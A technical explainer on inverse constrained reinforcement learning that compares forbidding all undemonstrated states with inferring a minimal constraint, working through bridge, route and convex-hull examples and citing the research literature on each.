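# Undemonstrated states in constraint learning: forbid them all, or infer the smallest constraint

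## What safe demonstrations leave undecided

Constraint learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a system records a person or program that knows the prohibitions performing a task safely, then infers from the recording which situations and actions to avoid. The method suits prohibitions that people obey without spelling them out. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that should not break plates, whether it is making toast or cleaning the dishes. A human helper would not need to be told this, and a user could easily forget to tell the robot.

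The demonstrator is the person or policy whose safe, goal-directed behaviour the system records and learns from. However long the demonstrations run, they cover only part of the world, so the system must make some assumption about the rest.

### The decision problem

Researchers usually model such tasks as a Markov decision process, in which an agent acts one step at a time. A state describes the situation at a given step, such as a robot's position and speed, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. The agent receives a numerical reward for each state and action and tries to maximize the total. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The agent chooses actions according to a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in every state.

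A hard constraint forbids a set of state-action pairs, the constraint set C, however much reward they offer. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021), the constrained agent maximises J(π), the expected total reward of its policy π, subject to π(s, a) = 0 for every pair (s, a) in C. A soft constraint instead assigns each pair a cost and gives the agent a budget for the expected total, so a brief visit to a costly state may be acceptable. With a budget of zero, the soft constraint becomes a hard one.

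Constraints include physical limits as well as rules. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives the example of a generic driving model that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². Recordings of a particular car on a particular road may show no speeds above 100 km/h, because of the speed limit, and no accelerations above 4 m/s², because of the engine. Both the legal limit and the physical one belong in the constraint set.

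### Learning the constraint in a loop

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers C from demonstrations. It assumes that the nominal reward, which is the task reward without the constraints the demonstrator obeyed, is known. Anwar and colleagues justify this by observing that most tasks have the form "do this while not doing those other things". The thing to do is often easy to write as a reward, but the things not to do are harder to specify and have to be inferred from the demonstrations.

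Most methods then run a loop. The learner trains a policy to collect as much nominal reward as the current constraint permits, compares the policy's trajectories with the demonstrations, and revises the constraint to forbid places where its policy goes and the demonstrator does not. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this on a grid where the task is to reach a goal by the shortest path. In the first round the learner has no constraint and heads straight for the goal. The demonstrator's path bends away, so the learner forbids a region on its own path. In the second round it finds a new path, which also differs from the demonstrator's, and forbids another region. This continues until the learner's policy reproduces the demonstrations. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using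 Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), the revised constraint is a classifier chosen to separate the states the learner visits from those the demonstrator visits as sharply as possible.

Anwar and colleagues illustrate the underlying inference with a cartoon. An agent starts in the bottom-left corner and earns more the sooner it reaches a goal in the bottom-right corner. Two bridges lead across, and the lower one is shorter. A lion occupies the lower bridge in the real world but not in the simulator, so a policy trained in the simulator on reward alone takes the lower bridge and would be eaten on its first real run. The demonstrator knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge. A learner that knows the reward and observes this detour can infer that something must rule out the lower bridge, even if it has no concept of lions.

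### The third bridge

Suppose the cartoon has a third bridge, farther away than the other two. The route over the lower bridge takes 10 steps, the route over the upper bridge takes 14, and the route over the third takes 20. The demonstrator always crosses the upper bridge, so the lower and third bridges are equally absent from the recordings.

The two unused bridges differ as evidence. Since the demonstrator crosses the upper bridge safely, four constraint sets are possible: nothing forbidden, the lower bridge alone, the third bridge alone, or both. If the lower bridge were open, a demonstrator in a hurry would have taken 10 steps, so the two sets that leave it open are eliminated. The remaining two both forbid the lower bridge and differ only on the third. Under either, the best route takes 14 steps, so the demonstrator behaves identically, and more recordings of the same task would add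 nothing. Kim and colleagues make the general point that if two constraints differ only on states the demonstrator never visits, it is unclear how to break the tie.

Many constraints can fit the same safe demonstrations, even in a toy problem. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) counted 256 constraints consistent with four demonstrations in a small test. They then enumerated the trajectories that would have served the demonstrator's objective better than the ones demonstrated and treated each of them as unsafe, which left 3 possible constraints.

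When several constraint sets explain the demonstrations equally well, a system that has to act needs a rule for choosing among them, and the literature offers two. A state or state-action pair is covered if it appears in the demonstrations and uncovered if it does not. The forbid-unseen rule forbids every uncovered state. The minimal-constraint rule forbids only the smallest constraint set that explains the observed avoidance and allows the rest. Of the three bridges, the forbid-unseen rule closes the lower and the third, while the minimal-constraint rule closes only the lower one.

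Unless something prevents it, the loop tends towards the forbid-unseen rule. A learner that always takes the best permitted route would stop revising once it had closed the lower bridge, because it would then match the demonstrator. Many practical learners, however, keep some randomness in their choices. As Kim and colleagues explain, such a learner puts some probability on every reachable state, so it will sometimes cross the third bridge, and the revising objective then favours forbidding that bridge too. Scobee and Sastry reach the same conclusion statistically. If any set of pairs may serve as the constraint, the demonstrations are always most probable under the set that forbids everything they don't cover. Liu and colleagues call this the trivial solution in their survey. The minimal-constraint rule therefore needs something extra to enforce it, such as a penalty on the size of the constraint.

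Both ideas also appear in a single paper. In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) state the goal of ICRL as recovering the minimum constraint set that best explains the data. Later they remark that if no demonstrator visited some place, it is reasonable to infer that the place is unsafe. This inference does little harm in their tests, which use simulated robots with a limit on how far each may move in one direction. They chose the limits so that a robot unaware of them would break them in pursuit of reward, so every forbidden region resembles the lower bridge. If a region offers no reward, like the third bridge, the demonstrators' absence from it does not support the inference.

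### Two ways to be wrong

The disagreement matters little while the task stays the same, because both rules send the learner over the upper bridge. It starts to matter when a flood carries the upper bridge away, or when the goal moves to a spot beside the third. The forbid-unseen rule then leaves the learner nowhere to cross, while the minimal-constraint rule lets it cross the third bridge, even though the demonstrations don't show whether that bridge is safe.

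| Error | On the third bridge | Rule that risks it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe state counts as forbidden (over-restriction) | The bridge is sound and the learner refuses it | Forbid-unseen | Lost reward, and at worst no permitted route at all |
| A dangerous state counts as allowed (uncovered violation) | A second lion lives there and the learner crosses | Minimal-constraint | A breach of the true constraint where no demonstration reached |

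Published experiments show both errors. Scobee and Sastry tested a version of the minimal-constraint rule on a nine-by-nine grid with the start in the bottom-left corner and the goal in the bottom-right. The true constraints included a ban on diagonal moves up and to the left. Their algorithm missed that ban because nobody travelling to the right would make such a move, so its absence from 100 demonstrations was unsurprising. The omission is harmless on this task, but an agent that carried the learned constraint to a task with its goal in the upper left would break the ban at once.

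In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) tested an algorithm of the same family, which adds a forbidden state only when doing so makes the demonstrations sufficiently more probable. Their demonstrators crossed a six-by-six grid on which water tiles were off limits. The algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several safe, dry tiles that no demonstrator had entered. The number of needless prohibitions depends on a threshold that the designer sets. Shah and colleagues explain that the algorithm misses real constraints if the threshold is too high, and forbids terrain the demonstrators merely disliked if it is too low. The minimal-constraint rule therefore risks both errors in the table, in proportions that the designer partly controls. The forbid-unseen rule, applied strictly, can allow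 a dangerous state only if a demonstrator went there.

### What the demonstrator has to be like

These inferences depend on assumptions about the demonstrator that have changed little over the years. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) still assume that the demonstrations obey the constraint, are at least locally optimal, and pursue a reward the learner knows.

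Both rules depend on the demonstrations being safe. They treat every covered state as allowed, so a single reckless crossing of the lower bridge makes it allowed under either rule. Scobee and Sastry note that their algorithm can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and that it may otherwise learn a less restrictive set. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of unsafe demonstrations in their benchmark by mixing random actions into the demonstrator's behaviour. In one test, with a simulated running robot, 20%, 50% and 80% of the demonstrated trajectories contained violations. As that share rose, the learners violated constraints more often and earned lower rewards. Two methods that train a classifier to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's were affected most. A method based on the probability of the demonstrations was affected least, although its performance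 also dropped sharply at 80%.

One way to relax the assumption that every demonstration satisfies the constraint is to have people rank groups of demonstrations. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) uses these rankings to learn from demonstrations that violate the constraint to different degrees. This requires someone who can tell the better groups from the worse.

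Inferring a constraint from a detour, as in the lion example, assumes that the demonstrator is nearly optimal and so had a reason for the detour. A demonstrator who takes the upper bridge out of habit, or who has never noticed the lower one, produces the same recording, and the minimal-constraint rule then forbids the lower bridge even if it is safe. Scobee and Sastry relax the assumption by modelling the demonstrator as noisily optimal, so that higher-reward trajectories are more probable but poor ones remain possible. One odd detour is then weak evidence of a constraint, while a hundred identical detours are strong evidence, provided they don't come from a shared habit.

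Zhang and colleagues use a weaker condition, local optimality, which requires only that no small change to the trajectory would improve it. Demonstrations meet this condition more easily, but the learner can infer less from it. If small changes to the route over the upper bridge gain nothing, the learner can infer something about the ground near the route, but not whether the demonstrator ever compared the two bridges. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for higher-reward alternatives close to the demonstrations.

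How close to optimal the demonstrations must be depends on what the constraint will be used for. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds of their loop, the learner earns at least as much nominal reward as the demonstrator while its excess constraint violation shrinks towards zero. The proof holds even when the demonstrator is safe but not optimal, but it covers only performance on the demonstrated task. The learned constraint may not be the true one, so a practitioner who wants to reuse it on another task needs more than this guarantee.

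ICRL fixes the reward in advance because different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. When the fixed reward is wrong, the learner mistakes preferences for constraints. Shah and colleagues use the example of city drivers, some of whom want the shortest route while others prefer a longer, more scenic one. A learner that assumes they all want the shortest route will treat each scenic detour as evidence that the direct road is forbidden.

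The distinction between a preference and a prohibition matters when the environment changes, as an example from the survey shows. The shortest path goes through some state and has a reward of 10, while the second-best path avoids that state and has a reward of 9. The demonstrator always takes the second path. A hard constraint on the state would explain this, but so would a penalty of 1.5 for entering it, which lowers the shortest path's reward to 8.5. In a new environment, the second path's reward is only 8. A learner that inferred the constraint still avoids the state, while one that inferred the penalty now goes through it.

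Shah and colleagues respond by learning the preferences along with the constraint. Their demonstrators came in two types, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks, and each type supplied ten unlabeled trajectories. The algorithm sorted the trajectories into groups, fitted a reward to each group and looked for a constraint common to both. Sorting helped only slightly. On a score that combines precision and recall for forbidden states, two groups reached 0.91 and a single pooled group 0.89, with standard deviations above 0.12 across 50 runs. The pooled version also learned its reward from the data, so the comparison measures the harm of mixing two types of demonstrator and does not test a wrong reward.

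The forbid-unseen rule depends much less on this last pair of assumptions. It infers the constraint from coverage alone, so a clumsy demonstrator does no harm and may even help by visiting more states. It also doesn't require a known reward. Kim and colleagues credit this advantage to work by Lindner and others, which treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and lets the learner choose only among mixtures of the demonstrated trajectories, but they add that a learner restricted to replaying what it has seen may perform very poorly on any new task.

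## Weighing what a state's absence tells

A rule based only on coverage treats the lower bridge and the third bridge alike, since neither appears in the recordings. To tell them apart, the learner has to estimate how often the demonstrator would have used each bridge if it had been open. A bridge's absence is evidence that it is forbidden only to the extent that the reward would have led the demonstrator to use it.

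### A model of the demonstrator's choices

The usual estimate comes from the maximum-entropy model, which Scobee and Sastry adapted from earlier work by Ziebart and others on inferring rewards. The model gives every complete trajectory τ a probability. If τ breaks the constraint, its probability is 0. Otherwise it is

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Here R(τ) is the trajectory's total nominal reward, and Z, the partition function, is the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories that the constraint set allows. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. One extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e (about 2.7) times as probable. Forbidding a trajectory removes its term from Z, which raises the probability of every remaining trajectory by the same factor.

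In their survey, Liu and colleagues attribute the randomness to bounded rationality, meaning that people settle for satisfactory choices rather than the best ones. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, instead attribute it to the learner's uncertainty about the demonstrator's reward. The formula is exact only when each action has one certain outcome.

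### Four routes

Suppose four routes, A, B, C and D, lead from a start to a goal. Each passes through its own middle state, so forbidding that state closes only that route. The routes have lengths 2, 3, 4 and 8, and the reward for each is minus its length. A demonstrator makes ten trips, seven by B and three by C. This example is invented, and its figures are calculated from the formula above.

| Route | Length | exp(reward) | Share of trips, all routes open | Share of trips, A closed | Trips seen |
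|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1353 | 0.664 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0.0498 | 0.244 | 0.727 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 0.0183 | 0.090 | 0.268 | 3 |
| D | 8 | 0.0003 | 0.002 | 0.0049 | 0 |

With all four routes open, a single trip would avoid A with probability 0.336, and ten independent trips would all avoid it with probability 0.336^10, or about 0.00002. A prohibition on A therefore explains ten such trips much better than chance does.

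Once A is closed, 0.49% of trips should pass through D if D is open. Ten trips would then all miss D with probability 0.95, so its absence from them is very weak evidence that it is closed. At the common 5% threshold, three trips without A would be surprising if A were open, whereas D would have to be missing from about 610 trips.

D's expected share triples when A closes, because the demonstrator then has fewer alternatives. The learner should therefore take into account the constraints it has already inferred when it weighs each absence.

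Stocking and colleagues turn this reasoning into a probability that a constraint exists. Let Φ be the probability that one trip would pass through a state if nothing forbade it, and let p be the probability, before any trips, that the state is forbidden. After N trips without a visit, Bayes' rule gives

P(forbidden) = p / (p + (1 − Φ)^N × (1 − p))

Their paper prints a minus sign in the denominator where Bayes' rule requires a plus. Suppose p is 10% for each route. Ten trips raise the probability that A is forbidden from 10% to 99.98%. With A already closed, they raise the probability that D is forbidden from 10% to only 10.5%. If p were 90%, the same trips would raise D's probability from 90% to 90.4%. The learner's conclusion about D therefore depends almost entirely on its starting assumption.

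The formula covers one candidate constraint at a time. Stocking and colleagues note that computing the probabilities of all possible combinations of constraints soon becomes intractable.

In a larger environment the learner can't compute Φ by listing every trajectory. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm instead steps forward through time, tracking the share of trajectories that have entered each state at least once. A trajectory that lingers in a state therefore adds to that state's Φ only once.

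Stocking and colleagues applied the method to a simulated pendulum, dividing its possible angles and speeds into 100 cells and forbidding one. After nine demonstrations, with a suitable time step, the forbidden cell ranked among the five most likely candidates. The demonstrations also missed many safe cells, so a ranking by coverage alone could not have distinguished it from them. The true constraint matched a grid cell exactly, which favoured the method. In a second test, on a pendulum of variable length, the constraint did not line up with the grid, but the two most likely cells after five demonstrations still matched it closely.

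A larger candidate region intercepts more trajectories, so it tends to have a larger Φ whether or not it contains anything dangerous. Stocking and colleagues therefore recommend using candidates of equal size.

### Why likelihood alone forbids everything unseen

The formula also gives a short proof that the trivial solution, which forbids everything the demonstrations left out, always makes them most probable.

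Take N independent demonstrations and a constraint set that none of them violates. The probability of the whole recording is the product of the N individual probabilities:

P(recording) = exp(total reward of all demonstrations) / Z^N

If we forbid one more state s that no demonstration visits, the sum Z becomes Z′. The numerator stays the same because every demonstration remains allowed and keeps its reward. Z′ lacks the terms for trajectories through s, which are all positive, so it cannot exceed Z. The probability of the recording is multiplied by (Z/Z′)^N, which is at least 1 and equals 1 only if no allowed trajectory passed through s.

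Forbidding an unvisited state therefore never makes the recording less probable, while forbidding a visited one reduces its probability to 0. An unrestricted search can end up forbidding every unvisited state, and no other constraint set would make the recording more probable. The same argument works for state-action pairs. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) finds a similar structure where actions have uncertain outcomes. Among the constraint sets that allow every demonstration, the likeliest is the one with the smallest value of a quantity that plays the role of Z.

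In the four-route example, closing A makes the ten trips about 55,000 times as probable. Closing D as well makes them only 5% more probable, but the search for a maximum accepts both closures. Scobee and Sastry derive that search from the assumption that all constraint sets are equally probable beforehand. If the learner computes the whole distribution from the same assumption, then after the ten trips the set that forbids A and D has a probability of 51%, and the set that forbids only A has 49%. The search returns only the first set and doesn't show that the second is almost as probable.

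Neither rule follows from the data alone. The forbid-unseen rule treats a 5% improvement like a 55,000-fold one, while the minimal-constraint rule adds a preference for small sets that isn't in the recording. Scobee and Sastry get this preference from a greedy algorithm that adds one constraint at a time and stops when the improvement falls below a threshold. They also suggest limiting the search to a library of plausible constraints drawn from knowledge of the system. If no constraint in the library covers D alone, the algorithm can't forbid only D.

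Some methods skip the constraint set and train a classifier to estimate how likely a state or action is to belong to the demonstrations, then use that estimate as its probability of being safe. Judged by membership alone, A and D look the same. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes two problems with multiplying these estimates along a trajectory. One unfamiliar step can make an otherwise good trajectory count as unsafe, which leads to very conservative behaviour. But where the classifier gives a probability of around 0.5, a large enough reward can outweigh the uncertainty and lead the agent through states that may be dangerous.

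### Three kinds of uncovered state

Uncovered states fall into three kinds according to why the demonstrator might have stayed away.

**Attractive and avoided.** The model predicts regular visits to these states, but the recordings show none. Route A and the lower bridge are examples. Each further trip multiplies the probability of a chance absence by 1 − Φ, so the evidence for a constraint grows quickly. Both rules forbid these states, which is justified if the model of the demonstrator is right.

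Some states are absent because they are **unattractive**, meaning the demonstrator could have gone there but had little reason to. Examples are Route D, the third bridge and the up-left diagonal moves in Scobee and Sastry's grid. More demonstrations of the same task barely help show whether such states are forbidden, and the two rules disagree about them.

A state can go unvisited because other constraints make it unattractive. Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor and used their algorithm to locate it. The algorithm marked only some of the cells that the obstacle occupied. With those cells forbidden, visits to the rest were already unlikely, so the lack of visits to them was little evidence that they were forbidden too. The algorithm also marked three cells outside the obstacle.

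Changing the task can make a state attractive to a demonstrator who would otherwise have no reason to visit it. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses this by choosing start and goal states for which the demonstrator's best route is likely to touch the part of the constraint boundary that is still uncertain.

Some states do not lie on any trajectory the demonstrator could have completed. Stocking and colleagues dropped 35 of the 100 randomly drawn pairs of start and end states from their pendulum tests because the simulated expert could not get from one to the other in the five seconds allowed. If no allowed trajectory reaches a state, Φ is 0 and forbidding the state leaves Z unchanged. The recording is then equally probable with or without the prohibition, however long it runs.

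The demonstrator could have reached some other states but never thought of them. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who is drawn to an expensive packet of peanuts by its flashy wrapping and buys it, never noticing that a cheaper packet with more peanuts is also available. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

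The demonstrator who has never noticed the lower bridge misleads a constraint learner in the same way. If the demonstrator in the four-route example doesn't know that A exists, they divide their trips among B, C and D in the same shares as if A were forbidden, so the learner can't distinguish ignorance from prohibition however many trips it observes. A looks attractive but avoided, and the probability of that avoidance arising by chance is 0.00002. To separate the two explanations, the learner needs information from outside the recordings, such as the demonstrator's answer when asked whether they knew of the route.

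Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulated grids containing lava, where the robot inferred a reward instead of a constraint and was wrong about which options the simulated human had considered. The median loss was zero in every class of error, so most mismatches left the robot's best policy unchanged. The average loss varied widely between classes, and a few cases had very large losses. In a further test, the human considered only paths that ended at the goal and so had to demonstrate a long one that crossed lava. The robot assumed that the human had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava but did not end at the goal, so it inferred a badly wrong reward.

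### When the learner has the reward wrong

How a state is classified depends on the model as well as on the state. Suppose route A runs along a noisy road that the demonstrator dislikes as much as four extra steps, and the nominal reward leaves this out. The demonstrator then treats A like a route of length 6. With every route open, the demonstrator would take A on only 3.5% of trips, and the probability that ten trips would all miss it is 0.70. A is therefore an unattractive state, but the learner uses only length, so it still classes A as attractive and avoided and forbids a safe route.

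The learner can also make the opposite error and miss a real constraint. Suppose D passes a view that the demonstrator values as much as six steps saved, which makes it as appealing as a route of length 2. With A closed, the demonstrator would take D on two trips in three if it were open, and the probability of ten trips without it would be about 0.00002. D's absence would then be as strong evidence of a constraint as A's absence was in the original example. A learner that knows only the route lengths would not treat D's absence as unusual and would leave D open.

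These examples change the reward by a known amount, but Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) studied a learner that knows only a range of possible costs, in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*. Their method labels a state unsafe only if it is unsafe under every constraint and cost consistent with the demonstrations, and safe only if it is safe under all of them. It leaves the rest as unsure.

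Chou and colleagues tested two ranges of possible cost functions on the same demonstrations, which went around a box-shaped obstacle. The first range had only two unknown weights, but they could be negative, so the demonstrator might have wanted the longest path instead of the shortest. The detours could then be explained without an obstacle, and the method could not classify any state as safe or unsafe. The second range had 20 unknown weights, all of which penalised longer paths, and the method recovered the obstacle exactly. The number of unknown weights therefore mattered less than whether they allowed for a demonstrator who would make the detour without an obstacle. They also show that uncertainty about the cost can only reduce what the learner can establish.

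When a practitioner can observe the same task without the suspected constraint, they can learn the reward instead of assuming it. In their obstacle experiment, Scobee and Sastry learned the nominal reward from people who crossed the floor while it was still empty.

### When the demonstrator is less rational, or differently rational

The full version of Scobee and Sastry's model has a parameter β that multiplies the reward inside the exponential. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches a perfect optimiser. The four-route figures use β = 1.

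Lowering β to 0.25 models a much less careful demonstrator. The probability of ten trips without A rises from 0.00002 to 0.008, which weakens the evidence that A is forbidden. The probability of ten trips without D, with A closed, falls from 0.95 to 0.22, because a careless demonstrator would sometimes take D. A learner that mistakes a careful demonstrator for a careless one therefore overestimates the evidence against D and may forbid it without good reason.

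The covered routes give some information about β. Under the model, trips by B should outnumber trips by C by a factor of exp(β), since C is one step longer. Seven trips by B and three by C give an estimate of β = 0.85, but ten trips are too few for a precise estimate. If β were 0.25 and only B and C were open, the probability of seven or more trips by B would still be nearly 0.3.

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, use a margin in place of β. They assume that every demonstration earns at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best allowed reward, and the user sets δ according to how much they trust the demonstrator. A trajectory from the learner counts as suspicious only if its reward, reduced by the fraction δ, still matches the demonstration's, so a larger δ leaves fewer undemonstrated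 states whose absence needs explaining.

Even a suspicious trajectory doesn't show which of its states is forbidden, so Peng and Billard treat all its states as unlabelled. They then mark a state as forbidden if it lies farther than a chosen distance from the demonstrations. They note that if this distance is zero, nearly every unvisited state ends up forbidden. The distance expresses the user's belief about the size of the forbidden region, which the demonstrations alone don't determine.

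Neither β nor δ describes a demonstrator who errs in a consistent direction. The figure of 0.00002 for A assumes ten independent choices. If the demonstrator decided once, out of habit, not to use A, the ten trips amount to a single choice, with a probability of 0.34. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) addresses this kind of persistent error with a model that assigns probabilities to whole policies. In the paper's experiments, this model predicted human behaviour better than the standard noisy-choice model did. The paper adds that a model that can't explain people's behaviour when their reward is known can't be used to infer the right reward from behaviour alone.

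Short-sightedness is one such error. In a grid example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person who plans only a few steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because the other one is too far away to enter their plan. A learner that assumes ordinary noisy choice concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of the person hurt inference far more than the type of irrationality did. By the same logic, if a short-sighted demonstrator never reaches a distant, rewarding state, a constraint learner would infer that the state may be forbidden.

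The effect of a small modelling error depends on its form. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that small biases in behaviour, if chosen adversarially, can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. Under assumptions Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most linearly with the error in the model. These results concern rewards and don't automatically carry over to constraints, where a small change in the evidence can change whether a state is inferred to be allowed or forbidden.

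A practitioner can test how close a state is to that line by calculating how strong a hidden preference would have to be to explain the state's absence. For A, a dislike equivalent to 1.7 extra steps is enough to make the probability of ten trips without A one in twenty.

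## Forbidding every state that was never demonstrated

The forbid-unseen rule avoids these calculations because it depends only on whether a state appears in the recordings. The designer must still define what counts as appearing, and that definition determines how much of the world the rule forbids.

### Exact matches and thresholds

The crudest version forbids every state-action pair that does not appear in the recordings. This works on a small grid, where the learner can occupy the same cells as the demonstrator. A real robot never returns to exactly the same position at exactly the same speed, so a literal comparison would forbid even a repeat of a demonstrated walk. The designer therefore groups nearby states into cells and chooses their size. Suppose a camera records 100 positions of a person wandering over a floor two metres square. If the cells are one centimetre wide, the floor has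 40,000 of them, and the recorded positions cover at most 0.25%. If the cells are ten centimetres wide, the floor has 400, and the same positions may cover up to 25%.

A learner that uses only the recorded state-action pairs cannot break a hard constraint that the demonstrators obeyed, but it can still exceed a budget. Suppose a hospital lets each porter spend up to ten minutes per shift in an X-ray room, and the demonstrators spend five. The demonstrations may cover every position in the room, so forbidding everything undemonstrated would still let a robot stay there for the whole shift.

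A distance threshold permits any state within some distance of a demonstrated one. The designer chooses both the distance and how to measure it. If a state combines position and speed, recording speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second makes every difference in speed 3.6 times as large, so some states that were within the threshold now fall outside it.

A density threshold uses a model of how probable each state or action is in the recordings and forbids whatever falls below a chosen probability. It can therefore forbid rare things that the demonstrators did. If they braked hard once in 10,000 steps, it may rule out hard braking, which could be the only action that prevents a crash.

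A trained model's errors can also indicate that a state is new. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) lists several signals that robotics researchers use, including how badly a network reconstructs an image after compressing it and how much several models trained on the same data disagree about it. The designer chooses the models and the level of error that counts as new.

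### Mixtures of demonstrated policies

None of these versions enforces a budget on how often the learner may do something. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner et al., 2023) solves this by comparing whole policies instead of single states.

A policy π has feature expectations f(π), a list of its expected totals over one trip. For a driver, these might be the minutes spent above 100 km/h and the minutes spent within 20 metres of the car ahead. The hidden cost is a weighted sum of these totals, w · f(π), and a policy is safe if its cost is at most a budget b. The learner knows neither w nor b.

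Suppose k demonstrators each supply a policy that stays within the budget. The learner can mix them by drawing one at random before each trip, with probabilities λ₁ to λₖ, and following it to the end. The expected cost of the mixture is

w · (λ₁f(π₁) + … + λₖf(πₖ)) = λ₁(w · f(π₁)) + … + λₖ(w · f(πₖ)) ≤ b

The right-hand side is an average of numbers that are all at most b, so it can't exceed b. The argument works for any w and b, and for several constraints at once. It doesn't use the demonstrators' rewards, so it holds even if the demonstrators have different goals, pursue them badly, and don't reveal them.

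The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the demonstrations. With two demonstrations it is a line segment, and with three it is a triangle. The learner may follow any policy whose feature expectations lie in the hull, even one that resembles none of the demonstrations, because its expected cost equals that of the matching average.

Suppose one driver averages 4 minutes per trip above 100 km/h and none close behind another car, while a second averages 0 and 6 minutes. An even mixture gives 2 and 3, so any policy with those totals is safe. A policy with totals of 1 and 1 lies outside the hull, although it looks milder than either driver. The recordings are consistent with a strange rule that three times the first total plus twice the second must be at least 12. Both drivers give exactly 12, and the mild policy gives 5, which breaks the rule. If someone also demonstrates a parked car,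 with totals of 0 and 0, the strange rule no longer fits the demonstrations and the mild policy falls inside the hull.

The same reasoning applies to every policy outside the hull, because some flat boundary separates that policy from all the demonstrations, and that boundary could be the true constraint. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the hull is the largest set of policies that the demonstrations alone can guarantee are safe.

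They also prove that, if the demonstrators are nearly optimal, the hull grows with further demonstrations until it matches the true safe set. A demonstrator who maximizes a reward within the constraints reaches a corner of the safe set, and different rewards lead to different corners. A suboptimal demonstration that lies inside the existing hull does not enlarge it.

The guarantee only covers averages. A policy that spends 100 minutes in the X-ray room on one shift in 100 has the same expected total as a policy that spends one minute there on every shift. The learner must also estimate each f(π) from a limited number of recorded trips, so the boundary of the hull is uncertain.

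### Why one learned penalty is not enough

Lindner and colleagues prove that representing the constraint as a penalty instead of a hull can fail in two ways. In this approach, the learner uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from behaviour, then optimises that reward. In some constrained tasks, every reward that explains the demonstrator's policy also makes an unsafe policy optimal. When several demonstrators share a constraint but pursue different known rewards, there may be no single penalty that explains all their policies.

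An invented example shows both failures. Drivers may use a risky road for at most half of their trips. The risky road is worth 1 unit more than the safe one in one task and 10 units more in another. In both tasks, the best driver who obeys the rule takes the risky road on exactly half of the trips. In the first task, a learner would always take it if the penalty were below 1 and never take it if the penalty were above 1. At exactly 1 the learner is indifferent, so taking it half the time is optimal, but so is taking it every time, which breaks the rule. The second task needs a penalty of exactly 10, so no single penalty works for both.

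The difficulty comes from the budget. If the rules banned the risky road completely, any penalty above 10 would keep the learner off it in both tasks. Kim and colleagues point out that the second result doesn't apply to their own method either, because the method scales the learned constraint separately for each task.

Lindner and colleagues ran experiments on small grids and in a driving simulator with several constraints. The hull method produced safe driving, and its constraints stayed safe when transferred to other tasks and environments. Alternatives based on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning often performed poorly and learned unsafe policies.

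### The price on a new task

Kim and colleagues object that a learner limited to mixtures may be far from optimal on a new task. If the features include one entry for every state-action pair, any reward is a weighted sum of the features. A weighted sum over a convex hull always reaches its maximum at a corner, and every corner here is one of the demonstrations. The best permitted policy therefore earns exactly as much on any new task as the best single demonstration. If the goal moves beside the third bridge, which no demonstrator has crossed, no mixture gets the learner to the goal.

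One reply is that any method that permits more states needs more prior knowledge. Kim and colleagues assume that the learner is given the correct reward for each demonstrated task and that the true constraint belongs to a class of candidates chosen beforehand. If those assumptions hold, the learner can rule out many of the strange constraints that keep the hull small. If the reward is wrong, the learner is again open to the errors described in the previous section.

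A shorter list of features also leaves the learner more freedom. Many policies can spend the same number of minutes above 100 km/h and the same number close behind other cars, and the learner can choose whichever does best on the new task. This assumes that the short list contains everything the constraint depends on.

Demonstrations of more varied tasks also enlarge the hull, but someone has to collect them. The objection still holds for a practitioner who has a few similar demonstrations and a very different new task. In that case the method will stay safe on average but may achieve almost nothing.

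### Filters that keep a robot on familiar ground

Control engineers use versions of the forbid-unseen rule while a robot is running. A safety filter between the controller and the motors lets safe commands through and replaces the others. The filter has to step in while some action can still keep the robot in familiar states. If it checked only whether the current state was familiar, it would often act too late, because a car about to hit a wall may enter an unfamiliar state only after it can no longer stop.

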